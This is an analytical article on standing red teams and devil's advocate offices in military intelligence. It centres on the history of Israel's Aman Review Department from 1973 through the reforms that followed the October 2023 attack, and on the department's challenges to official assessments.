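# Standing red teams and devil's advocate offices in militaries and intelligence services

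## What red teams and devil's advocate offices do

A devil's advocate is a person or office that an organisation assigns to argue against its prevailing view, whether or not they believe the counter-argument. In military planning and intelligence work, a red team is a group that independently challenges its own side's plans, assumptions and assessments. Commanders often assemble such a group for one question and then disband it, but a few services keep a standing office, which is permanent and has its own posts and charter. Aman, Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate, set one up after Egypt and Syria surprised it in October 1973. The Dutch military intelligence service has had one since 2008, according to *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence* by Alexander Claver, who currently holds the post. Red teams and devil's advocates usually challenge a prevailing assessment,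 which is the judgment an organisation officially holds and passes to decision-makers, or a plan based on one.

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church. In the late sixteenth century Pope Sixtus V created the post of Promoter of the Faith, whose holder had to document every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood, even if he privately revered the candidate. People nicknamed him *advocatus diaboli*. The role lasted nearly four centuries, until a reform in 1983. *The Devil's Advocate*, a Hebrew book by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza (2023), cites the surge of canonisations over the next two decades as an example of what happens when an institution loses such a check. The loss of the role probably wasn't the only cause, since the same reform also lowered the number of miracles a candidate needed.

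The term "red team" is newer than "devil's advocate", and its meaning is less settled. It comes from the Cold War, when American officers took the Soviet, or red, side and looked for ways to defeat US plans. Monique Kardos and Patricia Dexter (2017), in *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming*, written for Australia's defence science agency, describe how the term then spread to almost any structured challenge. By 2003 the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board, in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, counted both playing the adversary and playing devil's advocate as red teaming.

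The older sense is still in use and causes confusion. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) uses "red cell" for people who adopt an enemy's viewpoint, for instance in a wargame. A red cell works out what the enemy would do to the plan, while a red team examines why the planners think it will work. Computer-security firms use "red team" for people who attack a client's network to test its defences. They use the term so loosely that The Cyber Scheme had to draw up standard wording for buyers in *Red Team Definition*. AI companies use it for testers who try to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output. People in those jobs probe a system from outside, and they can do the work well without questioning their own side's reasoning.

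### How a shared assumption survives the evidence

Suppose a neighbouring state masses three divisions near the border in October and announces its annual exercise. The intelligence service puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent. Over the following week it receives five reports: ammunition moving forward, reservists called up, leave cancelled, bridging equipment on the road, radios silent. Each fits an exercise but is one and a half times as likely if an attack is coming as it would be otherwise. A single report raises the probability only to about 7 per cent, and an analyst can honestly write "consistent with an exercise". If the reports are independent, all five together multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise the probability to 29 per cent. A service that explains away each report and returns to 5 per cent the next morning will miss this increase. Kardos and Dexter list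 the habits involved: confirmation bias, which is favouring confirmatory information or reading all information as confirmatory, and groupthink, which is going along with the group's consensus whatever one privately thinks. The *Red Team Handbook*, from the US Army's red team school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), describes an ordinary planning meeting in which people settle matters by what they believe the leader wants and what everyone knows to be true, while the most junior person may know of a problem and be afraid to mention it.

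### Four ways to challenge one assessment

A reviewer first has to write down the prevailing assessment in a form that could turn out false, such as "the neighbour will not attack before the end of November". "The neighbour's exercise is only an exercise" is too vague to challenge. Sternberg and colleagues complain that real assessments are often this vague. Their example is a judgment that a risk of miscalculation has made war more likely, which lets the analysts claim they were right whether or not war comes. Sometimes the prevailing assessment has not been written down at all, and the reviewer has to piece it together from meeting summaries and presentations.

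With the target fixed, the reviewer chooses where to stand. Sternberg and colleagues compare four positions:

| Approach | Stance towards the prevailing assessment | Direction of reasoning | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Opposite | From a general claim down to details | A complete thesis |
| Shadow team | Parallel | From details up to a general claim | A complete thesis |
| Alternative thinking | Different | From a general claim down to details | A complete thesis |
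| Peer review | Deeper into the same argument | From details up to a general claim | A series of observations |

The devil's advocate writes down a claim, such as "the neighbour will attack before the end of November", and gathers every report, assumption and argument that could support it, deliberately leaving out contrary evidence. The decision-maker then weighs two complete cases, as a judge does. *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations* (Ellerman, 2025) also compares the practice to adversarial courts, and to the loyal opposition in a parliament. The comparison with courts is good but limited, because a decision-maker, unlike a judge, does not have to hear the other side, and a devil's advocate, unlike a defence lawyer, is paid by the organisation whose view they challenge.

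A shadow team gives its real opinion. It reads the same raw intelligence as the analysts and needs to know the subject nearly as well as they do. It might conclude that the neighbour is indeed exercising but has deployed so that it could attack at a day's notice. If the two teams disagree, the discussion can focus on the points in dispute. If they agree, Sternberg and colleagues hold that the decision-maker can be more confident. How much more depends on whether the teams would make the same mistakes. Teams that trained in the same service and read the same intercepts are prone to do so, which makes their agreement weak evidence that they are right.

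Alternative thinking looks beyond whether the neighbour is preparing for war or holding an exercise. The neighbour's government may be moving troops to frighten a rival at home, or the danger may be that a counter-mobilisation will start a war neither side planned. The purpose is to find blind spots, including facts that several people in the organisation know but nobody has put together.

Peer review examines the reasoning behind an assessment. If the assessment relies, for example, on the fact that a neighbouring country has held military exercises every October for five years, the reviewer asks how large those exercises were, whether they involved reservists and how many separate sources support the claim. The reviewer then writes a note on what is strong, weak or unclear, but need not take a view on whether war is coming. Sternberg and colleagues equate this approach with the "red team",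 a narrower meaning than the term has in British or American usage.

They also report that Aman's office, the Review Department, has used all four to varying degrees over the years. Of the four, a shadow team needs the most expertise. A devil's advocate needs less, but everyone knows the advocate is playing a part, and laboratory groups have tended to respond better to authentic dissent from someone who actually holds the minority view.

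### Independence, access and influence

Independence is the freedom to choose subjects and publish conclusions without approval from those under review and without harm to one's career. Access is the right to see the raw information and drafts behind an assessment or plan, and to attend the meetings that shape it. Influence is how much a challenge changes an assessment, plan or decision. All three are desirable for an office, but arrangements that secure one tend to weaken another.

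American doctrine tends to favour independence. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, quotes a 2016 note in which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff call for red teams to be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from intelligence staffs, with a different chain of approval for their products. The UK Ministry of Defence sees an advantage in outsiders, who have no stake in the plan and do not share the planners' habits. But it warns that planners may resent and mistrust outsiders, or find them too inexpert to take seriously, and that an unscrupulous customer may use them for "hatchet jobs".

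For a permanent office the problem gets worse with time, because it has to keep working with the people it criticises. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza describe a confrontational style in which reviewers pick up tips in corridors, rely on outside experts and publish without warning. This unsettles people, as intended, but the office can also lose its place in the meetings where analysts debate, and its next paper is then late or misses something that everyone in the room knew. In the cooperative style, reviewers share findings in advance or write jointly with the analysts. They learn far more, but they come under steady pressure to adopt the views of a much larger organisation, and they find it awkward to criticise colleagues harshly. The three recommend a middle path, which is sensible but gives little guidance, since the right mixture depends on how much the analysts resist.

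The Dutch arrangement tries to avoid the dilemma by having the team report directly to the head of the service. Claver describes a small, autonomous team with full access to information, which discusses its reports with the analysts after submitting them. When the team began to assess the organisation's processes as well as its papers, some departments came to see it as management oversight rather than peer review, and it depended on senior leaders to keep going. In *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the Israeli book, Kobi Michael (2024) identifies the same dependence as the central paradox, because the office draws its standing from the system it is meant to challenge.

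A red team can have independence and access and still lack influence. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Alexandra Gerber (2026) recalls serving on the red team of US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, in 2012 and 2013. The command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would soon collapse. The red team disputed both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024. By Gerber's account, the planners acknowledged the red team's alternatives but could not begin a formal contingency plan without an order, and nobody required them to show the alternatives to the people making the decisions. This is one participant's memory, but the explanation is believable. Gerber proposes an obvious remedy, which is requiring planners to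 present the red team's findings to the commander and write down why they set them aside.

A small office also has to limit how much it writes and on how many subjects. According to Sternberg and colleagues, too much criticism on one subject makes the analysts doubt the office's fairness, covering too many subjects devalues its work, and if it writes too few papers, people can forget it exists.

### Where a challenge can enter

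In intelligence work, a reviewer can step in before anyone drafts anything, asking what the service would expect to see if the October exercise were cover for an attack, and whether anyone is looking for it. Changes are easy to make at this stage, but there is not yet a claim to test. Once a draft exists, the reviewer has a definite argument to test, and the analysts can accept a correction without losing face, but they can also bargain the criticism down. After publication, the text is fixed and its readers can see the dissent, but the analysts have a position to defend and a minister may already have acted on it. The Dutch office started at this stage, reviewing finished products.

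Military plans are based on the intelligence service's conclusions. For example, defence planners may assume that reservists will have four days' warning because the prevailing intelligence assessment implies it. A red team can start by questioning that assumption. The UK Ministry of Defence sets out a procedure for finding and testing such assumptions. Reviewers mark the assumptions that the planners state, then look for unstated ones behind words like "typically" and "generally". For each assumption, they ask what evidence supports it, when it might fail and what would happen to the plan if it did. They then rate it as supported, caveated or unsupported.

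Next the staff develops several courses of action, or candidate plans, for the commander to choose from. American staffs usually wargame each one and then compare the results. At this stage a challenger can question the enemy's moves or the criteria for the comparison, which may favour the option the commander already likes. But a wargame that opens with the reservists already in their trenches cannot reveal that they had twelve hours rather than four days, and neither can comparing the courses of action if they all rely on the same four days. Gerber makes the general point that wargames find flaws in a plan's execution while red teams find flaws in its conception, and that a plan can do well in a wargame while resting on a false assumption.

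A red team's last chance to challenge a plan comes with the order itself. Units are about to move, so a challenge that reopens the whole plan is unlikely to succeed. A narrower one may still work, such as naming the events that should make the staff revisit an assumption. Gerber suggests using forecasts as such a trigger and auditing the core assumptions every time the staff updates a plan.

### What can count as evidence

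There are several kinds of evidence on whether this work helps, all of them indirect. Institutional records show what powers an office had. Accounts of particular warnings show what it argued and how people received it. Official guidance shows what experienced practitioners recommend. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of an assigned dissenter, but in groups with much less at stake than a general staff. Tests of AI systems measure how well models write plans or find faults in them, which is relevant to the tools such an office might use or have to review.

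Shmuel Even, Shlomo Kashi and Victor Israel, veterans of the Review Department who wrote a chapter of the Israeli book, argue against judging the office by how often it was right. If a handful of officers really were more accurate than the whole analytical organisation, they say, Aman should replace the organisation with the handful. They would judge the office by its effect on how senior officers and analysts think, and they add that it costs so little that a few correct warnings would justify the expense. They seem right about accuracy, since an office that predicted war every year would eventually be right too. But the test they prefer is hard for outsiders to apply and hard for the office to fail, and all three worked there. They do warn readers that their case histories are one side's testimony.

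Some of the difficulty of judging these offices' effect would remain even if every archive were open. If the devil's advocate warns of an attack, the army mobilises and the neighbour sends its divisions home, the warning may have prevented a war or been a false alarm, and the outcome looks the same either way. When analysts correct a draft after a reviewer's comments, the published paper doesn't show the correction. Services also tend to create these offices after a disaster, when they are changing much else. Israel's reforms after 1973 introduced a devil's advocate office, a procedure for analysts to file dissenting opinions and a deliberate rivalry between intelligence agencies, so any later improvement has at least three possible causes.

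## The charter, powers and history of Israel's Review Department

### The failure of 1973

In early October 1973 Aman's analysts knew that Egypt and Syria were massing troops near Israel's lines, but judged war unlikely. Both armies attacked on 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Some people in Israeli intelligence had judged the threat differently. *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* (Oren, 2022) describes how the director of naval intelligence noticed unusual movements of Egyptian ships and issued a war warning to the fleet. Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, correctly warned the government, which did not heed him.

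The dissenter Israelis remember best was far more junior. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov (not the David Siman-Tov who co-wrote the 2023 Israeli book) was a research officer at Southern Command, the headquarters facing Egypt. At the start of October he wrote that the Egyptian exercise along the Suez Canal might be cover for an attack. His superior did not pass the paper on, and Aman's leaders learned of it only after the war. Sarit Shapira, an organisational consultant who headed Aman's behavioural scientists until mid-2023, says Israeli intelligence officers still learn his story as a model of courage.

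Politicians shared the mistake. Three days before the war the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, told colleagues that he wasn't worried about an Egyptian attack, mainly because the canal was an obstacle. Eli Zeira, then Aman's director, later complained that Prime Minister Golda Meir had not told him about secret diplomatic contacts with Egypt. If so, a devil's advocate inside Aman would not have known about them either, and any office that has access only to its parent service's information has the same limitation.

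### What the commission asked for and what Aman built

In November 1973 the government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. Its members found that the national leadership had been hearing only Aman's assessment, and they named Aman's dominance as a primary cause of the failure. Their remedy was competition between agencies, which they called pluralism. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, lists four recommendations:

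- an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, from outside the military;
- a stronger research unit in the Foreign Ministry, responsible for political analysis;
- an analysis unit in the Mossad;
- a narrower role for Aman's own research, which would deal only with military matters.

Many of the Agranat Commission's recommendations dated back ten years. In a 1963 report, Yigael Yadin, a retired general who later sat on the commission, and the cabinet secretary, Ze'ev Sherf, had called for an adviser and a stronger Foreign Ministry unit. The government of the day carried out little of that report, and the commission's recommendations fared only somewhat better. The Mossad acquired analysts, but Aman kept the largest analytical staff and the leading role in national assessments. Zamir later blamed Aman's resistance and the politics of 1974. By his account, the defence and foreign ministers,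 Shimon Peres and Yigal Alon, did not want Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin to gain so much authority over intelligence, and Rabin did not think the matter worth a quarrel. Later inquiries returned to the same issues. In 2004 a parliamentary team proposed giving political intelligence to the Mossad. In 2007 the Winograd Commission, which examined the previous year's Lebanon war, asked only that Aman improve for as long as no other body could replace it.

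Accounts disagree on whether the Agranat Commission also asked for the Review Department. A former deputy foreign minister, writing in The Jerusalem Post in 2026, calls the department one of the central outcomes of the commission's report. But Roll does not list it among the four recommendations, and Oren mentions it apart from the commission's two main proposals. All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures* credits Aman with the idea. Most likely, the commission asked for rivals outside Aman, and Aman responded by adding an internal critic. If so, the department was less secure, because an office that one director creates by order can lose its staff or standing under the next. Outside competition also stayed weak, leaving a handful of Aman's own officers to do much of the work of contradicting it.

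### From the Research Department to the director's office

Israelis usually call the office Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means "on the contrary". Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza date its founding to 1974, and their list of archive documents includes a summary of its first year, dated 18 November 1975. The summary is titled "Review in the Research Department", so the office began inside the organisation it was reviewing. Its 1975 charter provided for two officers, whose purpose was to prevent errors of assessment that could leave Israel without warning of an attack.

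Despite the nickname, they did not spend most of their time arguing the opposite case. Former heads of the department, in their chapter of the Israeli book, call formal Ipcha Mistabra papers rare, and think they carried more weight for that reason. Such a paper has to open with a short statement of the prevailing assessment, and then makes the case against it. If Aman's leaders find the contrary case reasonable, there must be something wrong with the prevailing assessment, and they are supposed to re-examine it and change it. (In practice they could simply decide that the contrary case was not reasonable.)

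In their routine work, reviewers checked assumptions, tested analogies, compared rival hypotheses and went back over past events to see what analysts had missed. They also commented on the method of Aman's annual intelligence estimate. Colonel Shlomo Kashi, who became head of the department in November 1999, kept a file of unsolved questions and went through it every month.

In 1983 Aman moved the office from the Research Division to directly under the director of Aman. The director's office issued the formal order establishing it as a department on 12 March 1984, so the change may have taken some months to complete. The move made the office more independent, since the head of research no longer commanded the people who criticised his analysts, but it did not settle what the department was for. In May 1984 an officer named Ephraim Kam wrote a paper on the "rules of the game" between review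 and research, and in 1987 he wrote another on the blurring of the boundary between them. When the department objected to options for action that Aman was discussing in October 1984, the head of research replied six days later in a document headed "Proportions". Aman's behavioural scientists surveyed the department's work in 1986, and in 1988 its organisation branch was still proposing an order to define the department. Titles and dates are weak evidence, but together these suggest that the department spent its first five years under the director arguing about its boundaries.

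### Gilboa's list of rights

Amos Gilboa, a brigadier general who once headed the Research Division, set out five rights that the department was supposed to have.

The department could choose its own subjects. This protects its independence, because a head of research who assigned the topics could keep the reviewers busy with harmless ones. In practice, the choice was limited. A staff of two or three has to leave most subjects alone. Some heads of the department wanted to examine operations, intelligence collection and the build-up of forces as well as written assessments, but Sternberg and colleagues report that these heads struggled to show the necessary competence or to persuade people that such matters were their business.

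Nobody outside the department could edit its papers. This too protected its independence, and it stopped the analysts under review from bargaining a criticism down before anyone senior read it. But the rule protected only the text, and the writer still had to find another job in Aman afterwards.

The sources conflict on the reviewers' right of access to raw material. Gilboa writes that they read intercepts and agents' reports themselves, so they need not depend on the analysts' selection. According to the Jerusalem Post article, they rely mainly on finished products and research summaries, and so depend on the same selection they were meant to question. Two cases support Gilboa's account. In the early 2000s, a reviewer named Yossi Ben-Ari shut himself in a room for about a month and went through all the evidence on a single question. In 2003, Kashi searched Aman's databases himself and found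 reports whose meaning, he believed, the analysts had not grasped.

Both accounts can be true, because a right to read everything is of little use to someone without the time to do it. If, to use invented numbers, two reviewers could each read 200 raw reports a day and Aman took in 20,000, they would see 2 per cent of the material and would need somebody's summaries to decide which 2 per cent. Michael's review of the Israeli book describes the same problem. According to the book, the flood of data has widened the gap between the department and the rest of Aman, both in how much material they can go over and in technical skill. A reviewer can still test one claim against all the evidence, as Ben-Ari did, but two people can't read everything to find a report that nobody else noticed.

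Gilboa's list also includes the right to attend discussions, which lets the reviewer speak before others settle on a view. Here too, practice could differ from the rule. In 2006, two months after the Lebanon war, Kashi learned by chance that the chief of staff was holding an inquiry into an incident. Kashi had written a letter about the incident's background three years earlier, but nobody had invited him, and he had to ask Aman's director to take him along. Secrecy can also limit who attends. Shapira describes a custom in Aman of sending some officers out of the room when especially sensitive operations are discussed, and suspects that it partly serves to show who matters.

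The last right was to distribute papers to national leaders. It gives the department a chance to influence them even when Aman has rejected its argument, and it makes a paper harder to suppress. According to the former heads, the department's papers on one disputed question got a better hearing in Prime Minister Ehud Barak's office in 1999 and 2000 than in Aman. The department relied on Barak's military secretary and his intelligence aide to keep the prime minister informed. Without aides who do this, a paper sent to the prime minister's office may have no effect.

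The department has no right to a reply from the recipients of its papers. After his search in 2003, Kashi sent a letter to naval intelligence, whose research section drafted an answer but never sent it. In the draft, the section said it already knew of the reports Kashi had found and gave reasons for discounting them, which he could have disputed if he had received it. There is also no recorded response to a May 2000 paper in which the department challenged Aman's reading of an adversary's motives. The department's freedom to state its view was well protected, but almost nothing obliged others to answer. Gerber proposes that American planners write down why they reject a red team's findings, and the same requirement would fill this gap.

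### Dissent without a special office

Any officer in Aman may also take a minority view to the director, bypassing their commanders, and analysts can write "Another Opinion" papers disagreeing with their department's conclusions. This right directly addresses the problem in Siman-Tov's case, since a superior can no longer lawfully block the paper. It also produces authentic dissent from people who know the subject.

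Officers have made little use of "personal opinion" papers, at least in one case that the former heads examined closely. In the years before Israel left southern Lebanon in 2000, the Research Division had a firm view of what would follow, and the Review Department disputed it. Kashi, who then held other posts, wrote such papers on the dissenting side. The former heads could find no others by the division's researchers, and they recall no open support from its working ranks. Some of the other analysts probably disagreed with the official view but did not think it worth saying so, although they may all have sincerely agreed with it.

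Shapira suggests that career pressure is the reason. Under a career system that the Israeli military introduced in 2016, an officer who isn't promoted to lieutenant colonel may have to leave at about 35. Promotion depends heavily on commanders' opinions, and Shapira calls the years before it an exhausting race in which officers are likely to think twice before contradicting a superior. Aman's director knew of the problem and invited lieutenant colonels and colonels to write to him personally about whatever the organisation was neglecting, but many were still reluctant to speak up. Shapira draws on her own long service and interviews with six retired senior officers, which make her explanation believable but can't show how large the effect is.

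Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza conclude that there will be no culture of review without an institution of review. They argue that few analysts will look for their own blind spots, because people defend their own ideas and analysts' identity depends on their intellect. Ofer Shelah, a former member of parliament, puts more emphasis on culture in an essay on the failure of 2023. Israel has reorganised its intelligence agencies several times, but he thinks the root problem is a rigid hierarchy and conformist discussion, which no structure can cure by itself. The Lebanon case partly supports both views, because the standing office dissented when individual analysts did not, but then failed to persuade those who had kept quiet.

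### How the department lost ground

In Michael's summary, the Israeli book divides the department's history into four periods, with ups and downs that partly followed the attitudes of successive directors of Aman. The book describes a strong link between the department's effectiveness and how far the director trusted its head, and it also stresses the relationship among those two and the head of research. The link is a judgment based on interviews and documents rather than a measurement, and it could run both ways, since a director may come to trust a reviewer whose work is good. Even so, the finding is awkward for an office meant to be independent, because it suggests that how useful the rights on Gilboa's list are depends on the director, even though the rights themselves stay the same.

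The most obvious reason is promotion. The 1983 move freed the department's head from the head of research but not from the director, who signs Aman's assessments and takes the blame if they are wrong. The Jerusalem Post article calls this the department's fundamental flaw, because officers will find it hard to advance if they criticise the people who control promotions. The argument is sound but incomplete, since directors do sometimes want a critic and an officer near retirement has little to lose. Kashi's persistence suggests that personality also matters.

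Over the decades Aman's collection units grew enormously, above all Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, but the Review Department did not grow with them. It had two officers when Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023, according to an Army Radio report relayed by All Israel News. Their authority covered only the Research Division's assessments. If collectors neglected a source, or an operational unit misread one, the department had no authority to say so. This was a real gap in 2023. In May of that year, Roll recounts, Southern Command's intelligence officer warned that Unit 8200 was devoting too little effort to Gaza, and nobody fixed the problem.

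Tamir Hayman, who directed Aman from 2018 to 2021, had decided to turn the department into a civilian body. This could make it more or less independent. Civilians don't compete for the next rank and can stay long enough to master a subject. But a civilian adviser can be easier to leave out of a meeting than a colonel, and the most likely candidates are retired intelligence officers, who would be reviewing the people who trained them. It isn't clear how far the change had gone by October 2023, since Army Radio still counted officers in the department.

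Michael reports that the book describes limited and unsuccessful versions of the department in the Mossad and in Shin Bet, the domestic security service, and an unimpressive effort to create one for the whole intelligence community. Doron Matza, who co-wrote the book, headed the review department in Shin Bet's research unit. The lack of an effective counterpart in Shin Bet mattered for Gaza because Shin Bet shared the work of assessment there with Aman.

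Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the book's history of the department. The Jerusalem Post article treats it as a warning, issued seven months before the October attack, that Israel had pushed its reviewers to the margins. Michael stresses the book's argument that survival for five decades proves the institution stable and necessary. But survival is weak evidence of influence, because an office that costs almost nothing and that directors can ignore is easy to keep, and abolishing it after a failure like that of 1973 would be embarrassing. The book concedes that many people, including heads of the research bodies, doubt the department's worth. Its authors were also close to their subject. Sternberg once headed the department, and Aharon Haliva, Aman's director in 2023, supported the book's publication.

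Haliva was still director on 7 October. The prevailing assessment that Israel had deterred Hamas had persisted despite much contrary evidence and some disagreement from the Review Department that September. Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 surprise attack, concludes that the mechanisms for review and doubt failed in 2023 as they had in 1973. Yoni Hertz argues that an "artificial" mechanism such as the Review Department can't change the frame through which analysts interpret an adversary. Hertz would instead require every research paper to consider the full range of the adversary's possible actions, and have analysts regularly test their expectations against events. This would make the subject experts responsible for challenging assessments, but it would also leave them judging their own work, an arrangement the Review Department's founders had found inadequate.

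### The reforms since October 2023

In early 2025 Army Radio reported that Aman was expanding the department significantly. Its authority would extend to every unit in Aman, and its head, previously a colonel, would be a brigadier general. That would give the head the same rank as the leader of the Research Division, the main subject of its reviews. Equal rank matters because juniors in the service hesitate to contradict seniors. The change in rank also appears to reverse part of Hayman's decision, since the post would need a serving officer. All Israel News gives no figure for the department's new size.

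The wider authority is the riskier part of the reform. Earlier heads who tried to review collection and operations struggled to show that they were competent or entitled to do so, and Sternberg and colleagues advised that the department should do such work sparingly and on instruction from above. The reform provides that instruction, but it is harder to judge from outside whether it also provides enough people who understand signals collection or agent-running. If it does not, a larger department could review more of Aman's work but do it less well.

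In 2026 the department still answers to the director of Aman, who had decided to expand it, according to the Jerusalem Post article. A later director could decide to reverse the expansion. Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of the Research Division, wants Aman to go further and rethink how it forms assessments, who sits on its research teams and how it trains and reviews them.

### The proposal for a national oversight body

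The Jerusalem Post article, whose writer is now a senior researcher at the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security, proposes moving the task from the military to an independent national oversight body, established by law outside the defence establishment. The body would report regularly, and before critical decisions, to the prime minister, the defence minister, the security cabinet and the Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. It would have unrestricted access to raw data from all the intelligence agencies, and the staff and computing power to analyse it in parallel with Aman. Its strategists would work alongside technologists, psychologists and academics who had not made their careers in the military. The article cites a 2004 US law as a model.

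Before the October attack, Sternberg and his co-authors had raised the question of a national office established by law. The department's history supports the case for one. A director of Aman could not shrink such an office or hold up its head's promotion. The office could compare what Aman and Shin Bet each believed about Gaza, which no office inside Aman has the authority to do, and with enough staff it could make real use of its right to see raw material. A duty to report to parliament would make it harder for the government to lose an unwelcome paper, though it might tempt the office's staff to write with politicians in mind.

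Cost is one objection. Shmuel Even and Amos Granit, both former Aman officers, have argued that moving the centre of national assessment to a civilian organisation would be expensive. They were discussing a larger reform, but a body that analysed all the raw data in parallel with Aman would be nearly a second Aman. A smaller one would have the Review Department's old problem of more material than it could read. Staffing it would also be hard. According to the article, most people qualified to do the work are former senior officials who share the outlook of the present ones, while outside academics have never worked with secret sources. The mixed staff it proposes would need years to become expert, and would be learning from the agencies it oversaw.

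Oren doubts that another assessment would help much. Politicians like clear judgments and can grow impatient with a service that offers several. After 1973 the new director of Aman, Shlomo Gazit, presented Dayan with 18 options for what Syria might do, so that nobody could accuse him of recklessness again. Separate agencies can also make the same mistake, as several American ones did about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Aman had sole charge of assessing Egypt and Syria in 1973, but in 2023 Aman and Shin Bet both covered Gaza, and both misread Hamas. Oren would rather fill the existing posts with good people, free of ideological loyalties and ulterior motives, than reorganise again. That is fair advice, but it leaves open how to find such people and what would protect them once they disagreed with their superiors.

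The new body's readers may be a greater problem than its structure. Roll argues that the belief that Hamas was deterred came to a considerable extent from Israel's political leaders, who had built their Palestinian policy on it. If so, a body reporting to the prime minister would have been telling him that his own policy rested on a mistake. Legal status could have protected its staff from dismissal and got its paper to the cabinet and the Knesset committee, where someone less invested in the policy might have taken it up, but it could not have made the prime minister act on the paper.

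## When Israel's devil's advocates contradicted the official assessment

### Leaving Lebanon in 2000

By the late 1990s Israel had held a strip of southern Lebanon for more than a decade. A local militia, the South Lebanon Army, fought alongside Israeli troops, and Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Shia movement, attacked both. Ehud Barak became prime minister in 1999 after promising to bring the soldiers home. Aman's Research Division expected that if the troops left without an agreement, Hezbollah would take over the area up to the border and threaten the towns of northern Israel. The Review Department thought the division was overstating the danger.

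The department's papers reached the prime minister's office, where readers were more sympathetic than in Aman. The papers may have reassured Barak, but they probably didn't change his plans. The Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *Intelligence and Decision Making* summarises Amos Gilboa's study of the withdrawal, which draws on documents and long interviews with Barak and senior officers. According to the summary, Barak took the basic decisions without consulting Israeli intelligence. Aman had no part in the group that planned for the government's vote on 5 March 2000, and it wrote its first assessment of a withdrawal without an agreement only after Barak had made up his mind. As a former chief of staff, he felt he understood the military threat. He wanted to know whether the militia would hold together and how the United Nations would respond, and he had his own channels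 for both.

Israel left in May 2000. Gilboa finds that Aman was right about a good deal of what followed, including Hezbollah's complete takeover of the south and its treatment of the Shebaa Farms, a disputed area on the border, as a legitimate target. But Aman somewhat exaggerated the threat to northern Israel, and it played down what might restrain Hezbollah, especially the international legitimacy that Israel gained by complying with a UN resolution. This supports the department on the point in dispute. (The Mossad's papers exaggerated too, so competition between agencies did not correct the error.)

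The department's record also depends on when its forecasts are judged. Hezbollah seized three Israeli soldiers at the Shebaa Farms in October 2000, but the border was otherwise fairly quiet for years. In July 2006 another cross-border raid set off a war in which Hezbollah fired thousands of rockets into northern Israel. An observer would have favoured the department in 2003 but might not have by August 2006. Neither side had attached a date to its claim, a common reason such disputes are never settled.

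### An election and a missile

Before the Palestinian parliamentary election of January 2006, Israeli intelligence expected Fatah, President Mahmoud Abbas's party, to stay ahead of Hamas. The Review Department challenged that expectation, and Hamas won 74 of the 132 seats. This is weak evidence of the department's good judgment, because in a race between two serious parties, someone whose job is to argue against the official forecast will be right fairly often without any special insight. The result surprised Israel's leaders, so the challenge can't have changed their expectations much.

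The evidence is better in the case of the Hanit, an Israeli navy ship. On 14 July 2006, two days into the Lebanon war, Hezbollah struck the ship off Beirut with a C-802, a Chinese-designed anti-ship missile, and killed four sailors. The navy had assumed that Hezbollah had no such weapon. In 2003, Kashi had written to naval intelligence about this threat and about reports that he thought the analysts had misread, but he received no answer.

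Three years before the attack, Kashi warned in writing about a particular type of weapon and addressed the warning to the people responsible for the subject. The naval analysts may still have been reasonable in 2003 to think the missile unlikely, since both sides were interpreting the same reports. The worse mistake was that, by the time a ship sailed within range of the Lebanese coast, the missile was being treated as impossible. Keeping the ship's missile defences ready would have taken so little effort that it was worth doing even if the chance that Kashi was right had been only a few per cent.

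### Four attempts in September 2023

In 2023 the prevailing assessment was that Israel had deterred Hamas, which had governed Gaza since 2007. Aharon Haliva, Aman's director, had said publicly in September 2022 that quiet in Gaza would last at least five years. Aman held that Hamas did not want a wide war and was not preparing for one, according to the army's later summary of its investigation, quoted in Uri Bar-Joseph's essay in Maarachot, the Israeli military's journal. The Mossad agreed. Two weeks before the attack, it judged in a position paper described by Israel National News that Hamas's leaders in Gaza were not seeking a military confrontation, although they would not shrink from one that Israel forced on them.

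Aman was willing to give politicians bad news that year. Between March and July it warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in four letters that the domestic conflict over his judicial reforms was weakening Israel's deterrence. But the letters dealt with Lebanon, Iran and the West Bank. Kuperwasser, the former head of the Research Division, points out that they did not list Gaza as a place an enemy might attack from.

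The head of the Review Department then tried four times to change the assessment of Hamas. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays the details from a report by the Israeli television station Channel 12. He circulated written notes on 21 and 26 September and says they went to all the decision-makers in the military and political leadership. He also presented his argument at Aman's annual strategic assessment session on 26 September and repeated it the next day at a weekly debate before the director.

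His central claim was that Hamas would soon start a confrontation with Israel because its leaders saw their strategic situation changing. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normalizing relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. This resembles a standard explanation of preventive war, in which a party that expects to be weaker later has a motive to fight now. It was also a reason to doubt the analysts' main argument, that Hamas wanted quiet so it could improve living conditions in Gaza and secure its rule, because quiet would not have stopped a Saudi agreement.

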